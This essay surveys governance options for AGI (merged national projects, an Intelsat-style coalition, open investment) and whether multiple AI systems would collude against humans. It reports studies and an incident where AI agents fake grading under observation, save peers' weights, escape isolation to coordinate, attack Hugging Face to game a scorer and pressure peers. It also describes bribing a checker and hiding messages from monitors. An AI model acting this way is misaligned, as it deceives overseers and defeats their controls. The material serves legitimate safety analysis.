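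### A world that needs guarding

Bostrom's case for a singleton goes beyond AGI and arms races. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. No invention has destroyed civilisation so far, but that may be partly luck. Nuclear weapons, for example, require rare materials and large factories. If people could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, some would do it, and cities could not survive for long.

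In such a world, the authorities would have to stop almost every attempt. Suppose a million groups could each destroy civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The world would then face about one attempt a year. If police stopped 99% of attempts, the chance of catastrophe over a century would still be 63%. To reduce this to 1%, they would have to stop 99.99%. Police forces that good would probably need to watch nearly everyone, and states would have to ensure that no country sheltered the people responsible. Bostrom argues that the world has too little policing and too little global government for this.

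The argument is strong if such a technology is coming and nobody can build a defence against it. But mass surveillance would also give its operators the means to rule permanently, so a singleton would replace one danger with another. The argument supports a worldwide authority, and a merged American project would be one only if it dominated China or reached an agreement with it.

Some coordination problems may be solvable without a singleton. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI assistants could find and negotiate agreements among very large numbers of people, and that programs able to read each other's source code could confirm in advance that the others would keep a promise. These methods could help fishing fleets or rival companies, all of whom want an agreement to succeed, but they would not stop a group that wanted to destroy civilisation and had no interest in a bargain.

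### Premises that would change the conclusion

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that nobody should be confident that merging AGI projects would be good. They tentatively judge that it would be harmful because it would concentrate power, and they describe what would change their minds.

| They assume that | They might favour a merger if |
|---|---|
| The government can protect several projects from theft | Only a single project can be made secure enough |
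| Regulation can restrain a race between companies | Regulation fails |
| China would respond by speeding up | China lacks the chips to do so, or the American merger is unusually efficient |
| No known safeguards would reliably restrain a merged project | Someone designs safeguards that would |
| Power concentration is at least as serious as AI takeover or the spread of weapons | Either of those is much more likely than they think |
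| A merger is avoidable | A merger will happen anyway, so only its form is open |

AGI projects may not inevitably merge into one. As training costs rise, fewer companies can afford to compete, but there may still be room for more than one. If AGI would bring in $300 billion and cost $100 billion to train, three companies could split the revenue and each just cover its costs, provided that competition did not force prices down. A government could also control a project through contracts and regulation without owning it.

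Davidson and Hadshar also think that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements. One of their readers gave a practical reason to concentrate on design. A president and a few advisers would probably decide whether to merge the companies, but they would leave the details to officials who have more time to listen to outside advice.

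### What the first project could become

The design matters most if the first AGI project could end up governing the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this might happen even if nobody planned it. Someone has to decide which principles an AGI will follow and who settles unclear cases, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion then quickly produces superintelligence, the board controls systems that might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival. Nobody could then force the board to share its power, though it could choose to.

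A private company is the least likely to get this far, because its government has far more force and can take control of it. Other countries might restrain a government project by threatening war or refusing to supply chipmaking equipment. A coalition of governments would be harder to restrain from outside, because it would be stronger and might include all the countries that make this equipment. A coalition therefore protects its members from one another better than it protects everyone else.

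Forethought still favours a coalition of democracies, because its members could resist if one of them turned authoritarian. Part of the argument is based on how many people have a say. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies that number by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten. This reasoning assumes that each tenfold increase is equally valuable, which the billions of people left out might reasonably dispute.

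Forethought also recommends a temporary arrangement with fixed voting shares. If votes followed population, a country could gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

### Designs between one project and many

The designs below differ in who trains the most capable models, who decides how to use them and who can stop a project.

| Design | Who trains | Who controls | Who can veto |
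|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government project | The national government | Its courts and legislature, if they remain independent |
| Training-only project | One project, which trains and tests base models | Several companies that adapt and sell the models | The body that supervises the project |
| International project on the Intelsat model | Companies under contract | Member governments, with the United States holding 52% of votes | On major decisions, the United States or any four founding members |
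| Open global investment | One or more companies | Boards and shareholders | The host government |
| Several companies under common rules | Each company | Each company | A regulator that approves larger training runs |

A national project could include some internal checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that one team estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development while a different team manages the risks. It also recommends special auditors and plans for responding to theft of the model or an attempt by insiders to seize the project. These measures would help honest leaders notice mistakes but would do less to restrain dishonest leaders, who could replace or ignore the auditors.

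In the training-only design, the project could not sell services, lobby politicians or use its models for its own ends. Companies would compete to adapt the models, which would lower prices and spread access. The weakness of such rules, Davidson and Hadshar point out, is that they are a matter of policy. A monopoly has no rivals to take its customers, so it loses nothing if it stops serving them, unless someone can enforce the rules.

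The United States and its allies founded the international organisation Intelsat in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the initial agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some European members. Intelsat's satellites reached every continent within five years. A new agreement in 1973 limited the United States to 40% of the votes.

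Intelsat shows that a dominant country may share control of a valuable technology when it wants allies. The United States had the technology to build the satellite system alone, but it wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War. It would have more to lose by sharing AGI, though it also depends more on its allies now, because they make essential chip-making equipment. Intelsat did not prevent the Soviet Union from launching a rival system, but that system stayed small, and a Chinese AGI project might not.

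Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would pay companies for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, but the project might gain enough of a lead to pause when it needed to.

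The United States could settle most questions alone with its 52% of the votes. Releasing a model or changing its basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. To prevent the United States from taking over, Forethought proposes placing half the data centres abroad, giving every founder's leaders access to switches that shut the data centres down, and encrypting each model so that six founders must agree to unlock it.

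These safeguards depend on technology that may not be ready. A model has to be unlocked before it can run, so the founders would also have to trust the hardware on which that happens. The switches are also subject to the unilateralist's curse. If any one founder could use them, and each had an independent 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake, the project would have about a 17% chance of an unnecessary shutdown each year. Requiring several founders to agree would prevent most of these shutdowns, but it would also delay a justified one.

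**Open global investment.** *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes staying closer to the present arrangement. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign governments that owned shares would profit from the companies' success and have some say in their decisions, so they would have less reason to sabotage the companies. Bostrom does not expect this to persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects.

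He argues that nationalisation would be unfair because it would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares it with world share ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and the difference between them is a poor guide to who would have control. Under share ownership, the richest 1% of people might be able to outvote everyone else, because they own almost half of the world's wealth.

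Bostrom and Forethought disagree about which institutions would remain effective once AGI exists. Bostrom trusts property rights because courts have long enforced them and powerful people benefit from them. Forethought replies that company law was never meant to govern political power, and that a chief executive with AGI could ignore the board and the shareholders. Both could be right if property rights last until a company becomes more powerful than the courts. Bostrom intends his proposal for the period before full superintelligence. He suggests putting data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the host government broke its promises.

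He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, but he notes a drawback of having several. If one company refuses to develop a harmful product, a competitor may sell it instead. A single company would be freer to refuse, but also to misuse its position.

**Common rules.** Several companies could keep separate owners and models, with a regulator deciding when any of them may train a much more capable system. To limit the leading company's advantage, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the government require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. These rules would keep outside checks on each company and reduce the pressure to race. They would also give more people who might misuse capable models access to them, so they make more sense if misuse is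 fairly easy to defend against.

Bostrom notes that regulations take time to write, and that AI could change too fast for governments to keep up. Regulators might have to work inside the companies and make decisions on the spot. The result would then depend heavily on the judgement of a few people, as it would in a single project.

### Deterrence between states

Under any of these designs, China or another excluded state could still try to stop an American AGI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such interference could keep the peace. A state that saw a rival nearing AI dominance could sabotage its training runs, attack its data centres over the Internet and, as a last resort, bomb them. If every powerful state knows this, none should gain from a bid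 for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Deterrence of this kind would keep the world multipolar without requiring states to trust each other. It could also make a merger more dangerous, because one large national project looks more like a bid for dominance than several companies do. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that other nuclear powers might attack first if they merely believed that one project was about to take over.

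A major objection is that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is. Satellites can photograph missile silos and large data centres, but not a better training method. Suppose a state counts being dominated as a loss of 100, and striking its rival as a loss of 30, including the retaliation that might follow. It should strike if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30%. If the errors in its estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, it will strike by mistake about 9% of the time when the true chance is 10%, and fail to strike about 9% of the time when the true chance is 50%. With a standard deviation of 5 points, both mistakes are very rare.

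Secrecy protects a project against theft but leaves rivals guessing how advanced it is. Inspections and agreed limits would therefore make deterrence safer, though states that could arrange them might also be able to agree not to race. If a takeoff lasts only a few weeks, a government may have to decide whether to attack before its intelligence services have confirmed what is happening.

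## Whether many AI systems would act together against humans

One reason to want several AGI projects is that their AI systems could check one another. If one system tried to seize power, the others might expose or resist it because they would lose out if it succeeded. Some people extend this hope to systems that are all misaligned. As long as the systems have different goals, humans might set them to watch each other and reward any that reports a plot. This would fail if the systems had more to gain from cooperating with each other than with humans.

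### The argument that they would cooperate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin*, imagines a world that contains humanity and twenty superintelligences with different goals. He thinks the obvious outcome is that the twenty cooperate with each other but not with humans. The reasoning has four steps:

- Conflict destroys resources that each system could use for its own goals, so all of them gain by avoiding it.
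- Superintelligences can make agreements and check that the others will keep them.
- Humans cannot join these agreements, because they cannot understand a superintelligence well enough to know whether it will keep its word.
- The systems therefore settle their differences among themselves, and towards humans they behave like a single agent.

AI systems do not need similar goals to act together against humans. Suppose two systems each want to control everything, and humans may switch both off. Each would rather remove the humans and toss a coin for control, which gives it a 50% chance, than wait to be switched off. This reason to cooperate disappears if one system's gain is always the other's loss, because each would then be as willing to see both switched off as to toss the coin. Systems with unrelated goals, such as making paperclips and making staples, are not opposed in this way.

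Yudkowsky uses two AI systems to show how supervision could fail. One designs microscopic machines, and humans tell the other to check the designs for danger. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gains by approving a dangerous design, and the designer does not need to know what the checker wants. In a simpler version, the design contains the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between the two systems.

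Some writers think superintelligences could cooperate without communicating. If two systems reason in very similar ways, each can predict the other's decision by working out what it would do in the other's place. Each then expects that if it cooperates, the other will too. This is the most speculative version of the argument. Good reasoners should come to agree about facts, but their choices also depend on their goals, and they would still have to settle on one of many ways to divide the gains.

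A more ordinary version of the argument relies only on how often the parties talk. Rival colonial powers hated each other but still divided up other people's land, helped by diplomats who met constantly and understood each other well, while the local people could negotiate only now and then. AI systems could similarly exchange thousands of messages between one meeting with humans and the next. But history supports this version only partly. In eighteenth-century North America, Indigenous nations won concessions by playing France off against Britain, and they lost much of this leverage when France gave up its territory there in 1763. Both empires had wanted them as allies because they had warriors and knew the land. To play AI systems off against each other, humans would also need something that an AI system wanted.

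### Why rational parties sometimes fight

The argument assumes that superintelligences would avoid fighting each other. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war, when both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing in advance to its likely result. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, and each has a 50% chance of winning a war but would lose 10 by fighting it. Fighting is then worth 40 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each side between 40 and 60.

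Fearon found two main reasons why such a deal might fail, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also apply to AI systems:

- **Private information.** If each side has secret reasons to think it has a 70% chance of winning, each values war at 60 and demands at least that much. No division of 100 can satisfy both. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither believes the other.
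- **Inability to commit.** Suppose one side's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 20% by next year. War would then be worth only 10 to it, and its rival could demand nearly everything. The rival may promise not to do so, but nothing holds it to the promise. The declining side therefore does better to fight now, while war is still worth 40.

He also considered disputes over things the two sides cannot divide, but thought these less important because one side can usually compensate the other or they can draw lots.

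AI systems might overcome both obstacles because they are software. If two systems could read each other's code, each could see how strong the other was and whether it would keep a promise. They could also replace themselves with a joint successor that gives a fixed weight to each system's goals. If the weights matched their chances of winning a war, both would get about what they could expect from fighting, without the destruction. Neither original system would still exist, so neither could break the deal if the balance of power later shifted. Similarly, in the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, American and Chinese superintelligences design a new AI system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty.

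But building a shared successor would be hard. Nobody can yet read an AI model's goals from its weights. To know their successor's goals, the systems would have to solve the alignment problem that humans had failed to solve. Each would also have to make sure that the code it saw was what its rival was running, and that the rival had no hidden copies elsewhere. Either might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour while they were building it.

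Inspection can also destroy an advantage, because a system that knows of a flaw in its rival's defences cannot prove this without letting the rival repair the flaw. Superintelligences may find ways around these problems, perhaps with cryptographic proofs that establish a fact without revealing anything else. Until they do, Fearon's two obstacles apply to them too, and some could have good reason to fight.

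### Whether an alliance would leave humans out

Even if AI systems can bargain with each other, humans do not necessarily lose. War with humans also has drawbacks for an AI system, so one that can reach a settlement with its rivals has similar reasons to reach one with humanity. Such a settlement would depend on what humans could offer.

Suppose two misaligned AI systems each hold 40% of all power and humans hold 20%. Any two of the three parties together have a majority, so humans are as useful a partner as either AI system. If each pair is equally likely to form an alliance, humans are in the winning one two times out of three. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the largest party already has a majority and needs no ally.

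Humans can still be useful coalition partners when there are many AI systems. If twenty AI systems each hold 4% of the power and humans hold 20%, thirteen AI systems can form a majority without humans, but only eight are needed if humans join them.

These examples make several assumptions:

- Any majority wins with certainty and at no cost.
- Power simply adds up when parties join forces.
- The shares stay the same while the parties negotiate.
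- Any two parties find it equally easy to reach and keep a deal.
- No party prefers one partner to another for its own sake.

The assumption that any majority wins is especially favorable to humans. With shares of 49, 49 and 2, it makes humans as useful as they were with 20%, although in a real conflict their 2% would hardly matter. If an alliance's chance of winning instead equals its share of power, an AI system in the original example has an 80% chance of winning with the other AI system and a 60% chance with humans. Splitting the prize equally with the other system would give it 40% of the prize on average. To match that, humans would have to offer it two-thirds of the prize, keeping one-third. With only 2% of the power, they could keep about 4%.

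Whether deals last matters even more. With shares of 40, 40 and 20, a better offer can break any agreement. If the two AI systems agree to split everything equally, humans can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The excluded system can then offer the humans more than 40 to change sides. However the three divide the total of 100, some pair gets no more than 67 and could take everything by joining forces. The bidding stops only when two parties bind themselves to a deal. If the AI systems can do this by verifying each other's code and humans cannot, the AI systems are likely to make the final deal.

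Suppose two AI systems and humans are bargaining over a total of 100, and one system thinks the other is 95% likely to keep its word and humans are 60% likely to. An offer of 50 from the other system is then worth 47.5 to it. Humans would have to offer about 79 to match this, leaving themselves 21. If its trust in humans fell below 47.5%, even an offer of all 100 would not be enough. AI systems might have reason to distrust human promises, because a newly elected government could switch off a system that an earlier one had promised to protect. Constitutions and courts make some human promises more reliable, but only as long as humans have enough power to uphold them.

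Whether an AI system would join others against humans also depends on its goals. A system that wants as much as possible of something would prefer a 50% chance of getting all resources to a guaranteed 25% of them. A system whose satisfaction grows only with the square root of its resources would value the two options equally, and would prefer any guaranteed share above 25% to the gamble. Humans could therefore more easily win over systems whose goals are easy to satisfy, if the guarantee is believable.

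Some critics of Yudkowsky's argument expect partly aligned AIs to side with humans against the other AIs. They think developers are unlikely to build twenty superintelligences without making any of them at least partly aligned. Those AIs would find it easier to agree with humans and with each other, while the rest would share little beyond a wish to win. One critic compares this to the Second World War, when the democracies fought together against dictatorships that had few shared aims. Another replies that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much of the fighting on the democracies' side. The war is better evidence that states ally against a common threat, whatever their values, than that the best-intentioned side attracts the strongest partners.

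Partly aligned systems could still make a compromise that is bad for people, because systems with the same error would have no reason to correct it. A compromise might work out well if their errors are opposite. For example, if one system wanted to keep humans alive but make them feel less pleasure, and another wanted to increase their pleasure, they might agree to keep people alive and leave their feelings alone.

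### Drexler's reply

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that very capable AI systems would not necessarily collude, because collusion depends on conditions that the people who set up the systems can choose.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | A single refusal can ruin it |
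| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They interact repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little of what the others do |
| They all know that they are in this situation | They lack knowledge of their situation |

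Drexler thinks good engineering already favours the conditions on the right. To get a reliable plan, an organisation could have several different models propose plans and several others look for faults in them. Humans would choose a plan, specialised systems would carry it out in small steps, and other systems would check the budget and report problems. Each model would start afresh on every task, so it could not build a relationship with the others. Drexler concludes that people could get trustworthy answers from superintelligent systems without trusting any one of them.

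If twenty systems examine a dangerous plan and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%, compared with 14% for three systems. If humans shut down every system involved in the plot except the one that reported it, each system also has a selfish reason to report first.

This protection is weaker when the systems' choices are correlated, for example because they share a hidden flaw. If twenty copies always make the same choice, the chance of a report stays at 5%. Drexler accepts that when several copies might support each other's deceptions, humans should treat them as a single source of information.

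A report also helps only if humans believe it. The plotters could claim that the informer was lying or had misunderstood, and humans might be unable to judge a dispute between superintelligences. Drexler's method works best when the informer can point to something that humans can check themselves, such as a faulty calculation or an unauthorised payment.

Another objection is that AI systems will often be connected to the Internet, because they are most useful there, and it is hard to control what they say to one another online. They could hide messages in ordinary text, using phrasing too subtle for a human reader to notice. Some readers accept Drexler's argument for large and carefully designed groups, but think that when only two systems check each other, collusion becomes almost certain as the systems become superintelligent.

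Having more AI systems may not always make a plot against humans harder. Dictators often keep their inner circle small because a rebel in a large one can more easily find enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replies that large human conspiracies are also more likely to contain a defector. Both can be right, because more members make a plot more fragile if it needs everyone's cooperation or silence, but provide more potential recruits if it needs only some of them.

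In a discussion with Drexler, Yudkowsky conceded that developers could perhaps keep relatively weak AGI systems from cooperating. He asked how such systems would prevent someone else's stronger system from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that they could help humans design and build defences in advance, while defenders still had far more resources than any future attacker. This plan depends on the offence-defence balance, and on whether these weaker, specialised systems can do the work before a less careful developer builds something more powerful.

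Drexler is also describing what one organisation can do with systems it controls. In a multipolar world, rival developers choose their own models, and those models may interact for years over channels that no single controller supervises. So even if Drexler is right that collusion is avoidable, several competing developers would each have to make the effort to avoid it.

### Experiments with language models

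Researchers have begun to test whether existing language models collude or protect each other. *Colosseum* (2026) looks for collusion that nobody has asked for. Several AI agents (models that can take actions as well as produce text) work on a joint task, and the experimenters give two of them a secret channel without telling them to favour themselves. They measure how much the group loses and how much the pair gains compared with a control in which all the agents talk on one public channel. They also instruct other pairs to maximise their combined reward, which shows what deliberate collusion looks like.

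The comparison used a small sample of ten random seeds (different sets of chance variations), with two runs for each. The agents' messages also varied in style between models, so generalising from a single model would be unwise. The design isolates the effect of having a secret channel, but because the experimenters supply the channel, it cannot show whether agents would create one themselves.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, tested whether a model would protect another model when its task threatened the other model's survival. In one setting, a model had to grade its peers. Fortune (2026) reported that it sometimes pretended to grade accurately when it thought humans were watching, and altered the scores or saved a peer's weights elsewhere when it thought they were not. Song said the prompt did not mention protecting the peer.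 The model learned about their relationship from documents it found during the task.

All eight models in the study protected peers in some way, at rates of up to 99%. They came from six developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese companies Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek), so the tendency is not limited to one company's training. This does not establish whether a model would protect a competitor's model as readily as one from its own developer, which an alliance between rivals would require.

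The researchers do not know why the models did this. In Fortune (2026), they suggest a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The models may also be imitating how people in their training data protect each other. The explanation matters because a general aversion to harming agents would protect humans too, whereas solidarity among AI systems would not. In the three-party example, solidarity would make each AI system prefer the other as a partner even when humans offered just as much.

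None of these explanations involves a bargain. The models protected peers without getting anything in return, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about superintelligences that cooperate because each expects to gain. A more capable system with settled goals of its own might protect a rival only when doing so served those goals.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of AI agents acting together against their developer's wishes happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on computer security tasks and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of them found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board. Many then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists the main findings of the reports that OpenAI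 and two independent research organisations published on 26 August.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence about how the agents cooperated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

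About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board (58%) joined the attack, but many of the others were not on the board at the time. Of the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. At least one agent declined to take part because it judged the attack malicious. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small minority used the board, and the figures don't show what the rest would have done.

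Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they wanted to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and were not trying to harm people or take power. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they expected the information to be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

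The agents soon organised themselves, though nobody had assigned them roles. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with that agent. The agents also developed conventions for claiming shared resources, vetoing a plan or telling others to stop. These did not always work, and some projects broke down into conflict. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that METR identified. The attack had also produced little of use for fooling the scorer.

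Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimps pressed them hard, for example by arguing that they could no longer get a passing score. The group got its members to make these sacrifices without inspecting anyone's code or making binding agreements.

This is evidence against the view that large-scale cooperation between AI agents requires superintelligence. It is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about twenty superintelligences, because the agents had, in Fearon's terms, almost nothing to fight over. One agent's passing score did not hurt another, and a method of fooling the scorer would have helped them all. The incident does not show how they would have behaved if only one could win.

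It is also consistent with Drexler's argument, because most of the conditions he considers favourable to collusion were present. Once the agents had found the board, they could communicate freely, see the results of each other's work and respond over several days. The attack did not need every agent, so the few that stayed out could not stop it. But one of Drexler's remedies is to limit communication, and OpenAI had intended to do that. A design meant to prevent collusion does not work if the agents can find another way to communicate.

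METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was so much of it, and those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI defined the period under investigation and could remove confidential information, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents it studied would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

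Several models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent unreleased model, but all were OpenAI's. Copies of one model, and models from one developer, share much of their training and may be especially inclined to cooperate. The incident is therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI's agents would cooperate with those of Google or a Chinese developer, especially if their controllers had told them to compete. It is more relevant to a single AGI project that hopes to have copies of its own models supervise one another.

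## Arguments that polarity makes no difference to safety

Some people who worry about advanced AI think it hardly matters how many powerful systems there are. They could mean any of three things:

- The number of systems does not change the chance of a catastrophe.
- The number does not change what people should do.
- The number tells people nothing new once they know certain other facts, such as how fast AI is improving.

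Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a single system would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, all from misalignment, and ten systems would also bring a 20% risk, all from war between them. The number of systems then has no effect on the size of the risk, but people should work on alignment if they expect one system and on preventing war if they expect ten. Ten systems could also be far more dangerous than one without this changing what people should do, if nobody can influence the number and the same precautions work best either way. Finally, a fact can matter but add no information once another fact is known. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but a cook who has measured the air pressure learns nothing more about the boiling point from the altitude.

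### Humans could lose to one system or to many

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues that the important question is whether nearly all humans permanently lose power. They could lose it to many misaligned AI systems that compete and cooperate with one another, so he objects to the common assumption that the main threat is one system taking over the world. Humans similarly decide what happens to chimpanzees today, even though no single person or institution rules the world.

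The argument assumes that the catastrophe is humans losing power, no matter who gains it, and that a group of misaligned systems can take power from humans even if none of them dominates the rest. Both premises are plausible, and together they show that having many systems doesn't guarantee safety. But they don't show that the number of systems makes no difference to the risk, because a world with one dominant system and a world with many could both be dangerous to different degrees.

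Carlsmith concludes only that knowing whether takeoff will produce one dominant system does not settle how great the risk is. He thinks humanity's position would be tenuous after any kind of takeoff if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in misaligned ways, and if those systems drove and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. When almost every system is misaligned, the number of systems can't make much difference to how many are on humanity's side. But the number may affect whether those conditions arise. Carlsmith expects that when careless companies profit from unreliable systems, careful companies will come under pressure to use them too. He also points out that an attempt to seize power may fail if the opposition is strong enough, and that the opposition could include other misaligned systems.

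Wu concludes that in all the end states he considers, people would be better off with several competing AI systems than with a single dominant one, though they might be miserable either way. The chimpanzee comparison only partly supports this. Some people clear the forests where chimpanzees live, while others pay for reserves and campaign against experiments on them. A world government might have wiped chimpanzees out if it cared only about farmland, or protected them much better than today's divided humanity does if it cared about wildlife. If the same is true of AI, dividing power makes both the best and the worst outcomes less likely.

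### Whether divided power makes imperfect values less costly

How much people would gain from divided power depends partly on whether value fragility is true. This is the claim that a very powerful system whose values differ even slightly from those of humans will create a future that is nearly worthless to them. The reasoning is that similar goals lead to similar actions only if nobody pursues them to an extreme. A system that wants people to be happy and one that wants people to say they are happy might both begin by curing diseases. With unlimited power, the second system might fill the planet with machines that say they are happy.

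It is hard to explain why this problem would be less serious when several systems share power, though many people feel that it is. If one system wants only paperclips, another only staples and a third only drawing pins, humans gain nothing when the three divide the universe among themselves.

Having more AI systems may make it more likely that at least one has the right values. Suppose each system has an independent 5% chance of having them, and the systems divide all resources equally. With a single system, there is a 5% chance that all resources are used according to the right values. With a hundred systems, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one has the right values, but on average such systems control only 5% of the resources. Someone who thinks that doubling the resources used this way makes the future twice as good should be indifferent between one system and a hundred. Someone who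 thinks that people could flourish with a small part of the universe should strongly prefer a hundred, provided that the systems with the right values can keep their share.

Rival AI systems might also stop one another from pursuing their goals to an extreme, but each could still do so within the territory it controlled. They might instead have to compromise, as people with different values do in a society. That would help humans only if the compromise took account of what humans want, which is not guaranteed if none of the systems shares human values.

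Value fragility also affects how much an AI system has to gain by seizing power. A system that wants paperclips might find a future run by humans as worthless as humans might find a future full of paperclips. Suppose a system values controlling everything at 100, leaving humans in charge at 40 and a failed attempt at 0. If it can act alone, it tries to seize power whenever its chance of success is above 40%. If it needs four partners and has to share equally with them, success is worth only 20, so it never tries. The number of systems can therefore change the risk even when none of them has the right values. But needing partners no longer deters the system if value fragility makes a human future worth almost nothing to it, because even a fifth of the universe would then be a large improvement.

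### Why AI systems might share a fate

Correlated alignment is the tendency of AI systems built in similar ways to be all aligned or all misaligned. If the correlation is nearly complete, adding systems neither protects people from misalignment nor makes it more likely. Some AI safety researchers expect this, for five reasons:

- Training an advanced system costs far more than running it. A developer that can afford the training can also run many copies, so it will adapt one system to many tasks instead of training a new one for each.
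- Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license the leading system than to train their own.
- Competitors that do train their own will copy the method that has already worked, because a failed training run is very expensive.
- Developers will use their first advanced systems to build later ones, which will probably have similar alignment.
- By the time small, reckless groups can build something equivalent to the first advanced system, the leading systems will be far more powerful.

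Military aircraft offer some support. Most fighter planes were biplanes in the First World War and metal monoplanes by the end of the Second, whichever country built them. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, because a single project developed two different atomic bomb designs at the same time in case one failed. The number of organisations building AI systems does not necessarily determine how similar those systems are.

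Critics reply that developers may use the same training methods and still get different models. After the main stage of training, developers fine-tune a model, or train it further for particular uses. A medical assistant and a trading program could start from the same model and end up with different goals. Defenders of the argument think fine-tuning mostly sets which task a general system does, without changing its underlying goals. Critics also expect different kinds of system to exist at once. People might know how to align a model that learns from text but not one that learns by trial and error to make money, and companies might use both.

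Developers could also change their methods after an accident, which would make later systems different from earlier ones. The defenders answer that organisations often keep using methods with known safety problems. They also expect very similar misaligned systems to wait for the same opportunity, so there might be no accident to learn from. One critic finds this implausible because people deceive each other all the time without waiting until they can take over the world.

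Even if every system is misaligned, the systems may have different goals. Some writers expect failed training to produce roughly random goals. Others think training methods favour certain simple substitutes for what developers intend, and that separate training runs would tend to produce the same ones. But systems with identical goals could still come into conflict if each seeks resources for itself, just as humans fight one another despite being built alike.

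A more basic weakness of the argument is that even if AI systems will either all be aligned or all be misaligned, the number of developers may affect which outcome occurs. If ten developers in a hurry all copy a flawed method, all ten systems are misaligned, but a single developer with no rivals might have taken the time to find the flaw. The argument also applies only to misalignment. Perfectly aligned systems could still fight on behalf of different governments, and a malicious controller could still misuse an obedient system.

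### How alike different developers' models are

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with an expected 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

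Whether two models come from the same company is sometimes a poor guide to how independent they are. In the group of 71, having the same developer raised agreement between two models by only about 2 percentage points. Agreement was more than 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the larger group, a shared developer and a shared design mattered more than accuracy. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, so using both would have added almost no variety. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

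Models from different developers could make more similar mistakes as AI improves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) divided 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. It found that mistakes were more similar in the more capable groups.

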